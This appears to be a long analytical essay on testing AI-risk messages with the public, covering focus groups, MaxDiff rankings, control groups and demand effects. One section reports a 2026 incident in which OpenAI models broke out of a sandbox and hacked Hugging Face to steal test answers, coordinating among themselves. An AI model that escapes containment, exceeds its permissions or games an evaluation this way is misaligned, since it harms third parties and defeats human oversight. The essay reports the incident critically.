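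Groups like these cannot establish the firm's further claim that its script makes a compelling case for safety guardrails and works with both sexes and both ideologies. In the first round, participants supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and many may have held that view before they arrived. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans want strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25% favour minimal regulation.

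Engagious also tested an opposing, "techno-optimistic" script and found its arguments weak. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. But Engagious says it writes the scripts for its focus groups and leads the discussions. If it wrote this one too, the poor result may reflect the script more than the case for optimism, since supporters of rapid AI development might have written a better one.

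### The Hugging Face story and its "sizable persuasive effect"

The July script's argument about catastrophic risk relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of a recent security incident, which it says had a "sizable persuasive effect".

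The incident took place that July, when OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could reach the outside only through a program for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database.

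The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious says that dangers they had seen as conjecture in July now seemed real. The story may well have had this effect, since it describes an actual event and people reacted to it immediately. But the claim that the effect was sizable rests on comparing the two rounds, which also differed in several other ways.

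The story replaced an argument that conservatives disliked, so the August script might have done better with them simply because it no longer relied on their trust in Musk, Altman and Amodei. To tell whether the story itself helped, Engagious would have needed to test a script with neither the executives nor the story.

Engagious also made other changes to the script. In August it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed people who were about to make that objection. It also replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better. The new line is in the opening part on current problems, and Engagious had planned the script on the theory that a convincing opening makes the catastrophic risks that follow more credible. If the theory is right, a better opening would have raised the later scores even without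 the story.

The participants may have differed as well. Engagious does not say in its summary whether it recruited new people for August. New groups this small could easily have been more open to the subject by chance. If the same people returned, they were hearing much of the argument for a second time.

The August sessions also took place two to three weeks later, when AI was in the news. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, the company had described another model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Still, a general shift in opinion is probably the weakest of these rival explanations. YouGov found in late July that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*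 (2026) reported that the polling centre AP-NORC had found 64% who thought so. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, but the figures don't suggest a large change.

"Sizable" is hard to assess because Engagious gives neither the dial scores nor the number of participants. A proper comparison would be an A/B test of two scripts that differ only in this passage.

People who hear the story outside a focus group may also hear someone dispute it. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh argues that the incident was "a chain of poor human decisions" and not a rogue AI escaping. On 26 August, six days after the last dial test, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the models had left one another messages and divided up the work. These tests did not measure how people would respond to a story that includes these details,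 or how well the shorter version would persuade people who had also heard a rebuttal.

### The mental models method

In the 1990s, researchers who studied hazards such as radon worked out where conversation belongs in developing a message. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out their method in the book *Risk Communication*. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear and then pass the draft around staff or committees for approval. The people who approve it may know very little about the audience, and if the message fails, its makers are tempted to blame the public.

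A mental model is a person's idea of how something happens, including any gaps and mistakes. The method compares the public's mental models with an expert one. Researchers start by drawing the expert model as an influence diagram, a chart of factors joined by arrows. An arrow runs from one factor to another if knowing the first should change what we expect of the second. In a diagram about AI, an arrow might run from "developers can check what goals a system has" to "the system escapes their control".

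Open interviews come next. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) explain in *Mental Models Interviews* that the interviewer tries to get people to talk as much as possible about the risk while suggesting as few ideas and terms as possible. "What do you think AI could do in ten years?" would suit this purpose better than "How worried are you about AI escaping human control?", which suggests a worry people may not have raised themselves. By this standard, most of Palisade's sessions were trials of a draft. The staff presented their own account, so they learned more about how people respond to it than about what those people would have said unprompted.

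Fischhoff and Kara Morgan write in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the interviews nearly always produce surprises. Many people assumed that radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, contaminates a home permanently, when owners can easily fix the problem. A leaflet that only stressed the danger would not have corrected this mistake. Sometimes the experts lack information too. In Kenya, food-safety specialists wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant and did not know that shoppers avoided treated meat because they feared the chemicals.

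A few dozen interviews can reveal that a belief exists but not how common it is, so the researchers then put the beliefs they have heard into a questionnaire for a much larger sample. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), for example, found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Ten random interviews would almost certainly include someone who thinks so, but could not show whether 40% of the public agreed or only 20%. A writer with room to correct only one misconception needs to know how common each one is. The Hugging Face story is an obvious choice for correcting the one in the Wisconsin survey, since nobody told the models to break into another company.

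The researchers then write a draft that builds on what people already know, fills the important gaps and corrects the common mistakes. In the simplest test, members of the audience read it and say aloud whatever comes to mind. This again reveals unclear passages, which the researchers revise before repeating the test.

The method suits AI risk less well than radon because the expert model is supposed to represent scientific knowledge, and experts on AI disagree about the danger. A team could mark the disputed arrows in its diagram and tell readers about the dispute. It should not treat every difference between a layperson and one group of experts as the layperson's mistake.

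Many researchers who use the mental models method stop before testing a message. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches made in 2014, found more than 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 studies that designed a message and tested it. Only five of those reported assigning people to messages at random. All 12 found some benefit, most often in what people knew afterwards. But the researchers had often written the knowledge questions themselves, and such questions can favour a message that happens to contain the answers.

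In one of the randomized studies, young women in the United States received information about contraception and sexually transmitted diseases, either in a video that the researchers had developed with the method or in a book or brochure. The women who received the video did not learn significantly more. Yet over the following six months, clinical tests found sexually transmitted diseases twice as often among the women who had received the printed material. Interviews helped the researchers write the video, but they needed the comparison to find out that it protected people better than print.

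## What to measure: appeal, understanding, belief or action

The researchers could see the contraception video's benefit only because they counted infections as well as testing what the women had learned. Anyone testing AI risk messages also has to choose what to measure, and that choice can change which message performs best.

The table lists seven outcomes a tester could measure. One is perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people say a message is, not how much it changes their views.

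| Outcome | Sample question or measure | Why a good result may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Does the person watch to the end? | People also watch things they find ridiculous |
| Perceived persuasiveness | "How convincing do you find this reason to worry about AI?" (1 to 9) | People may praise a message for repeating what they already think |
| Comprehension | "In your own words, why might developers lose control of an AI system?" | A reader can understand an argument and reject it |
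| Belief | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century?" (0% to 100%) | A believer may think that nobody can prevent it |
| Policy support | "How far do you support a ban on developing superintelligent AI?" (0 to 100) | A supporter may care much more about rent or health care |
| Importance | "Which three of these ten problems should the government tackle first?" | Someone may put AI first and leave the work to others |
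| Costly action | Does the person sign a petition, or donate part of the survey fee? | People may act because a friend asked them to |

People don't have to go through appeal, understanding, belief and action in order. Someone may sign a petition while understanding very little of it. Online views measure only attention.

Believing that AI poses an existential risk is easy to confuse with thinking that the risk should be a priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, measured both at a Harvard University event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The study had no control group, so there is no way to tell how much of the change came from the event.

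Someone who agrees that one problem is a priority can say the same about ten others, so asking people to rank problems is a stricter test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that politicians respond mainly to issues near the top of such lists. If so, a message that raises support for regulation but leaves AI near the bottom may achieve little.

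A message that makes a better impression on readers may also win no more support for a policy. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some read an argument written by a person, some read one written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 (OpenAI models that are now long out of date), and a control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. Compared with the control group, the AI-written arguments raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. The human-written arguments changed support by about the same amount, even though readers thought the AI-written ones came from better informed and more logical authors.

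### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

The best-known ranking of AI risk messages measures appeal. The Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations ran the survey behind it on 20 and 21 October 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues report the results. The three organisations recruited 1,063 people in the United States through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

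Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method is called MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

The simplest way to score message *j* is to count how often people chose it as most compelling (*Bⱼ*), subtract how often they chose it as least compelling (*Wⱼ*), and divide by the number of times it appeared (*Nⱼ*):

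scoreⱼ = (*Bⱼ* − *Wⱼ*) / *Nⱼ*.

Suppose 200 people each see the same four messages once.

| Invented message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 80 | 30 | +0.25 |
| Children | 60 | 40 | +0.10 |
| Weapons | 20 | 50 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 40 | 80 | −0.20 |

The extinction message has the lowest score, although it got twice as many votes for most compelling as the weapons message. It divides people, while the weapons message leaves most indifferent. A campaign that needs broad approval might drop the extinction message, but one looking for a few thousand committed volunteers might prefer it to the weapons message, and would miss this if it looked only at the scores.

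Real answers can also give two messages similar scores even though many more people called one of them the least effective. *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people* scores each message by taking the share of its 147 participants who called it the most effective and subtracting the share who called it the least effective. An appeal for a smoke-free campus scored 0.068, with 14.3% calling it the most effective and 7.5% the least. A warning about nicotine addiction scored 0.061, with 7.5% calling it the most effective and 1.4% the least.

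Researchers often replace the simple count with a statistical model, because a message can look good merely by appearing beside weak rivals. A common model gives each message a strength *uⱼ* and assumes that people choose it as the most compelling of the messages on the screen with probability

exp(*uⱼ*) / Σ exp(*uₖ*),

where the sum covers every message on the screen. A message with a strength of 1, shown with three rivals of strength 0, would win about 48% of the time instead of 25%. If all four strengths rise by 5, the probabilities stay exactly the same, because exp(5) multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. So the choices reveal how the messages compare with one another but not whether the whole set is strong or weak.

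### Jobs first, existential risk last

Jobs had the highest average score of the six themes. The children theme also did well, and its three messages had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last.

The forced choices are a strength of the study. On a rating scale, people can call every message very convincing, which makes the messages hard to rank. This happened in the Future of Life Institute's poll, where six reasons not to develop superhuman AI scored almost the same. In a MaxDiff survey, people have to reject something. The study also randomized which messages appeared together, so no theme was systematically compared with stronger messages.

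People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and even people without children ranked the theme of children second. Respondents aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner addressing retired people could reasonably start by testing a message about their grandchildren's future.

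Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. The paper's abstract still calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats this claim.

### Does last place mean that a theme doesn't work?

The survey by Trippenbach and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Existential risk messages could rank last and still persuade many people, for example if they raised support for AI regulation by five points while jobs messages raised it by eight. The ranking could look the same if jobs messages raised support by one point and existential risk messages lowered it by two. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to include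 a group that saw no AI message and to ask everyone about regulation afterwards.

The study also did not measure action. Its aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only picked messages from a screen. Its focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A jobs message may therefore be the most compelling of the 18 and still lead people to retrain rather than sign a petition.

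Each theme was represented by only a few messages, so a single weak one could change the theme's average. The mental health average was clearly negative with the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" and about zero without it. Unlucky wording could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

More respondents would not have solved this problem. If the scores of possible messages on a theme typically differ from their average by 20 points (a standard deviation of 20), the average of three randomly chosen messages has a standard error (the typical distance from the true value due to chance) of 20/√3, or about 12 points. It would still be about 12 points with a million respondents, because they would all be judging the same three messages. For the same reason, the theme's poor results among both men and women, or both young and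 old, don't confirm one another as much as they seem to. Reducing the error to about four points would take about 25 messages on existential risk.

The wording of the question also matters. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, extinction did at least as well as the other five reasons for caution, so people may accept it as a reason even if they find other AI topics more gripping to read about.

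Besides relying on the survey, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI messages, and they call for controlled studies of attitudes and behaviour.

They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, while news of suicides linked to chatbots caused large jumps in searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" also rose in August 2025. These searches are decent evidence that the suicides drew attention, but a weak measure of concern about extinction, because someone worried about extinction might search for other terms.

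If a campaign has room for one short line and wants Americans to find it compelling, the survey supports choosing the jobs or children messages in this set over the three about existential risk.

### When the highest-rated message doesn't win

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 56 short messages urging Americans to stay at home, then tested whether the favourites persuaded people (*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*). Research on persuasion had inspired 31 of the messages, and the other 25 came from a pool of 600 written by members of the public. In two preliminary surveys, 1,596 people each rated ten messages from 1 to 9 on questions such as how convincing they found the reason for staying at home.

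An experiment in May 2020 tested four of the highest-rated messages with 1,627 people. Each person was randomly assigned to see one of the four, a plain message based on official health advice, or no message. Participants reported how often they had recently taken precautions such as wearing a mask, and how often they intended to do so in the coming week. The outcome was the difference between the two.

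| Message | Rating above the plain message | Effect on intentions compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Repay the sacrifices of health workers | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Hospitals have limited capacity | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| A healthy 26-year-old is fighting for her life | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Protect the vulnerable | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Plain message | 0 | 0.11 |

The message about health workers had the highest rating but the smallest estimated effect, smaller even than the plain message's. It was the only one of the five whose advantage over no message was not statistically significant, although the abstract says all five did better. The standard errors were about 0.05, so the differences among the five could easily be due to chance, and none of the four favourites did significantly better than the plain message.

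Many states were reopening, and Pink and colleagues wondered whether the advice to stay at home had become outdated. They replaced it with advice to keep a distance, wear masks and wash hands, and ran the test again at the end of June. This time, the message about health workers increased intended precautions by 2.5 points more than the plain message did, on a 100-point scale. Two weeks later they repeated the comparison with 568 people under nearly identical conditions, and the estimated difference was −0.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

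The ratings may have helped slightly, though they did not identify a clear winner. The researchers designed the experiments to detect moderate or fairly small effects, so they could have missed a tiny advantage. Three of the four favourites had estimates a little above the plain message's in the first experiment, and all four did in the second. The ratings may also have correctly screened out some weak messages, but nobody tested the ones people had rated poorly, which included comparisons with war and appeals to patriotism.

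### Ratings predict people better than they predict messages

Health campaigns often use ratings, and researchers have argued for years about whether they should. The case for using them rests largely on correlations. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after adjusting for imprecise measurement. The abstract presents this as proof that such judgements are valuable for developing campaigns.

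Critics reply that this is a correlation across people, while a campaigner has to choose between messages. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* summarises the dispute by noting that a link across individuals need not hold across messages. An invented example shows how one link can exist without the other. A campaign randomly assigns people to read Message A or Message B, and half of each group is already worried about AI.

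| | Average rating | Share who sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Message A, worried readers | 8 | 50% |
| Message A, other readers | 4 | 10% |
| Message B, worried readers | 7 | 60% |
| Message B, other readers | 3 | 20% |

Under both messages, people who give high ratings are much more likely to sign. But Message A gets a higher average rating (6 against 5) and fewer signatures (30% against 40%). The ratings mostly reflect who was already worried. Similarly, a smoker who already plans to quit may admire an anti-smoking advertisement and then quit without having been influenced by it.

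In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages and found that the message rated as more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' ranks on perceived and actual persuasiveness was about −0.05.

People's answers about the issue itself, after reading a message, are a much better guide to which message works. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, report O'Keefe's later meta-analysis of 317 studies that each compared two messages. When studies measured both intentions and behaviour, the same message did better on both in 102 of 109 comparisons (94%). When they measured attitudes and behaviour, it did so in 49 of 60 (82%). A campaigner who cannot observe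 behaviour can therefore learn a lot by asking "do you intend to contact your representative?", as long as different people read different messages.

This method is better for choosing a message than for forecasting how many people will act. In their calculations, Tappin and Hewitt assume that six of every ten people a campaign persuades to favour vaccination get vaccinated, and they note that estimates from other research range from 33% to 55%. AI campaigners would need their own estimate of how many of the people they persuade sign a petition or make a phone call.

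Health communication researchers have answered O'Keefe with new experiments. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a trial of vaping-prevention advertisements as evidence against the critics. The trial randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to advertisements about health damage, advertisements about addiction, or neutral videos. The adolescents rated the advertisements higher than the neutral videos, and those who had seen the advertisements were less open to vaping three weeks later than those who had not.

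That gives some support to ratings, but the test was easy, since most campaigners could tell an anti-vaping advertisement from a neutral video about vaping without them. Choosing between the two sets of advertisements was harder. Adolescents rated the advertisements about health damage higher than those about addiction for how strongly they were affected by them, at 3.99 against 3.80 out of 5. Those who saw the health advertisements were also slightly less open to vaping afterwards, at 2.16 against 2.21 on a four-point scale. This difference is in the same direction as the ratings, but it is well within the range of chance and too small to settle the argument about ratings.

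The trial also suggests that ratings should ask about a message's effect on the viewer rather than the message's qualities. Asking viewers how much an advertisement discouraged them from vaping, for example, predicted their later openness to vaping better than asking whether it was powerful or attention-grabbing. For AI risk messages, "how much does this make you want the government to act?" is probably a better question than "how convincing is this?" It still asks people to judge a message, so I don't expect it to replace a comparison of separate groups.

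### The objection to optimizing for agreement

Some people who worry about AI dislike message testing even when it works. They would rather explain the danger at length to readers who can reply, and they fear that campaigners who adjust short messages to win agreement will end up manipulating people.

A group can drift toward exaggeration without anyone lying on purpose. Suppose it writes 20 drafts, four of which overstate the danger, and publishes the most persuasive one. The effects of the accurate drafts vary around their average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and overstatement adds two points on average. Even if the test measures every effect perfectly, the group will publish an overstated draft more than nine times in ten. AI makes this easier, because a campaign can now produce hundreds of drafts at almost no cost.

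True stories can mislead as well. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid accounts of harm that AI has already done, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. An advertisement about one teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot may therefore lead viewers to think such deaths are more common than they are, even if every fact in it is correct.

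Their strategy also raises a question of candour. They want campaigns to start with jobs and children partly because the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety testing, could also reduce catastrophic risks. A group can honestly support one law for several reasons. But if its main fear is extinction and it mentions only jobs because jobs test better, it is hiding its main reason from the people it asks for help.

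Fear alone is weak evidence that a message is manipulative. If the danger is real, a message that leaves people unconcerned also misleads them. A message should give readers a more accurate view of the danger, and a test can at least partly measure whether it does.

A tester could ask factual questions with known answers, for example whether the models that broke into Hugging Face were acting on a person's instructions. The tester could instead show everyone a sound argument about AI and a bad one after the message, and ask whether they accept each. Suppose that 50% of a control group accept the sound argument and 30% accept the bad one. The figures are 60% and 45% among readers of Message A, and 57% and 30% among readers of Message B. Message A wins more agreement with the sound argument, but it also makes people more gullible, because the gap between the two arguments shrinks from 20 points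 to 15, whereas Message B widens it to 27.

Such questions require someone to decide which arguments are bad, but experts disagree about much of the case for existential risk. A cautious tester would use only errors that people on both sides recognise, such as the claim that today's chatbots already command nuclear arsenals.

It is harder to give campaigns a reason to choose Message B, which wins three points less agreement. A campaign that reports signature counts to its donors has little reason to accept that loss. Groups that expect to address the same audience for years have somewhat more reason, since opponents will expose exaggerations and people may then distrust the next warning. A single petition drive may end before that distrust can affect it. Funders are better placed to change the incentive. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, could ask the creators it pays to report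 what viewers got right and wrong as well as how many agreed.

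## Why a test needs a control group

A before-and-after survey alone cannot show whether a message changed people's answers. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10%, watches a video about the danger, and then says 15%. The video may have persuaded her. But she may also have seen an alarming headline in between, or the first question may have started her thinking about something she had never considered. She may have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear, or had no clear figure in mind either time and given both answers casually.

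Random changes of this kind in people's answers largely cancel out in an average, because about as many people move down as up, but they inflate a count of people whose answers rose. If 30% of a sample answer differently the second time by chance, about half of them, or 15% of the sample, will give a higher answer. A campaign could then report that its video made 15% of viewers more concerned, even if the video had affected nobody.

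Random variation in people's answers is even more misleading if a campaigner looks only at the sceptics. Suppose everyone in a sample thinks the chance is about 20%, but each answer varies at random by up to ten points either way. The people who first said 10% gave an unusually low answer, and their second answers will average about 20%. Their estimates would appear to double even if they had seen no message, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

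### Subtracting what both arms share

A control group has to answer the same questions as the message arm, in the same format and over the same period. Write *M₁* and *M₂* for the average answers in the message arm before and after, and *C₁* and *C₂* for those in the control arm. The estimated treatment effect is

effect = (*M₂* − *M₁*) − (*C₂* − *C₁*).

Suppose a campaign asks 1,000 people to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, then asks them again a week later. A random half of them watch the campaign's video just before the second question.

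| Arm | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 20.0% | 26.0% | +6.0 points |
| Control | 20.4% | 24.4% | +4.0 points |

During that week, newspapers reported that an AI agent had shut down a hospital's computers, which raised everyone's estimates by 2.5 points. Answering the question once had also led people to take the risk more seriously, which added 1.5 points. Subtracting the control group's 4-point rise from the video group's 6-point rise leaves 2 points as the video's own effect. Without the control group, the campaign would have announced an effect three times as large. With it, the campaign doesn't need to know how the 4 points divide between the two causes, or even what the causes were.

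Subtracting the control group's average from the message group's removes only the influences the two groups share. If people who watch a warning feel they ought to sound worried, and people who read about skiing do not, the estimate will still include the effect of that pressure. The groups can also become less comparable when people quit. If sceptics abandon an alarming video halfway through and nobody abandons the text about skiing, the video group's average will leave out the people the video failed to persuade. Testers should therefore report how many people in each group finished.

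### The AI Impacts survey and its argument about music

AI Impacts included a placebo message when it surveyed Americans in 2024 about its ten arguments for AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the results. About 570 people took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of the arguments or the placebo, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. The placebo argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

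In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 points. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answers had each chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7% of the time.

The music text came third from bottom at raising people's estimates, ahead of two of the serious arguments, and third from top for being compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell good arguments from random noise. But the claim that AI will help to make music is easy to believe, and readers may have rated how well the text supported that claim, regardless of what the introduction said about threats. Under either explanation, the placebo revealed a problem with the ratings that would not have been visible in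 a survey of the ten real arguments alone.

Anyone who wants to know which argument works best, including jemist, has little evidence. With 500 people divided among eleven texts, each text has about 45 readers. If all eleven had the same effect, an average of about nine readers per text would raise their estimates. Chance alone would typically put the highest text at about 13 and the lowest at about five, a gap wide enough to make the ranking look impressive.

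Average changes are no more reliable. If everyone who moved did so by 25 points, which would give roughly the rise that AI Impacts found, the average change among 45 readers would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Only 45 people read the music text, so the most important comparison, between that text and the ten real arguments together, would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The result would be consistent with a true effect of either zero or five points.

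The survey did produce some ideas worth testing. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with bad goals ranked lower. The argument from expert opinion ranked last, and a reader of the post suggested an explanation. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, but half of the survey's participants had started at 11% or higher, so the experts' figure gave them a reason to be *less* worried. If this explanation is right, the message really did reassure people, and a campaigner should know that before quoting the figure.

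### How the answer box changes the answer

AI Impacts had some people type their estimate, while others used a slider or buttons marked with ranges. Estimates made with sliders changed more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower first estimates than the others. Nathan Young, who ran the survey with a colleague, suspected that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

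Answer buttons that cover a range can also exaggerate a small change of mind. AI Impacts converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, so the 1–5% button counted as about 2% and the 5–25% button as about 11%. Someone who wavered between 4% and 6% could therefore register a rise of nine percentage points. A control group that uses the same buttons will contain similar people, so subtracting its average change removes their effect.

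AI Impacts' first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from two later polls, and estimates rose overall. A reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the polls may have differed in other ways too. Showing the counterarguments to a random half of one sample would have shown whether they caused the difference.

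### An audience at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026 had no control group. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares themselves wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys.

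The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the study recorded each range by its midpoint. The median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which counts as 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same range again.

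People changing their answers at random would very rarely produce a split of 29 to six, and the audience can have heard little news during an hour in a lecture hall. So the event very probably raised their answers. It is harder to tell how much it raised their belief in the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after the talk, although the polling was anonymous. Some people who skipped the second survey may also have been unimpressed by the talk.

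Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, 60% went up and nobody went down, while none of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down. Learning could explain this pattern, since newcomers had the most to learn, but they may also be the easiest to sway by the mood of a room. The organisers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might well have decided that they had known very little.

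The organisers could easily have had a control group by asking a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half afterwards. The first half's answers would have shown what people thought without the talk. Politeness would still have affected the second half's answers.

### Do people answer to please the researcher?

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers that comes from guessing what the researcher wants. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tried to produce such effects by repeating five published experiments with more than 12,000 people online. In one, everyone read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Before the experiments, they gave randomly chosen participants information about what the researchers were looking for.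 If participants were eager to help, the measured effects should have grown, but on average they did not. Even offering money for the expected answers made a difference only occasionally.

The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) offers another explanation of Mummolo and Peterson's finding, as an objection to it, which is that many people who take online surveys don't read carefully enough to notice a hint. If this is right, demand effects are a smaller worry, but the message itself also has less chance to work. Jonathan de Quidt, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson review the wider evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

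That reassurance doesn't apply well to the Harvard audience. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from personal contact with researchers, and that someone who sees only one version of a text online can't easily work out what it is being compared with. People who had just spent an hour with Soares knew what he hoped they would conclude. A tester of AI risk messages could borrow Mummolo and Peterson's method and tell a randomly chosen half of each group what the campaign expects. If the message's effect is no larger among them, politeness probably isn't producing it.

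### Ten media items and no placebo

Alexia Georgiadis ran an earlier and larger before-and-after study for the Existential Risk Observatory. It consisted of ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Everyone in a survey saw the same article or video about the dangers of AI, such as a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's warnings or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The study had no control group, which would have seen an unrelated item or none.

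The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. With 500 participants, a rise of 6.8 points is too large to be explained by random changes in people's answers. Being asked twice probably explains little of it, because participants in AI Impacts' main poll also answered twice, and their estimates rose by only 1.3 points, including any effect of the arguments. This comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions, but it suggests that the articles and videos likely had some effect. Without a placebo, nobody can tell how large that effect was, and it could have been anywhere from about two to six points.

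The study's other measure is weaker. Participants ranked events that might cause human extinction, and Georgiadis counted a person's awareness as raised if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By this measure, the ten items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of viewers, averaging 40%. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI will easily think of AI when listing possible causes of extinction, whether or not the video persuaded them. The measure also ignored people who moved AI down. Applying the same rule to the estimates in AI Impacts' main poll would count awareness as raised in 20% of readers and leave out the 15% who became less worried.

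Otto also reports that videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. All three videos were in English, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch, so differences between the two audiences may explain part of the gap.

### Asking people how much they changed

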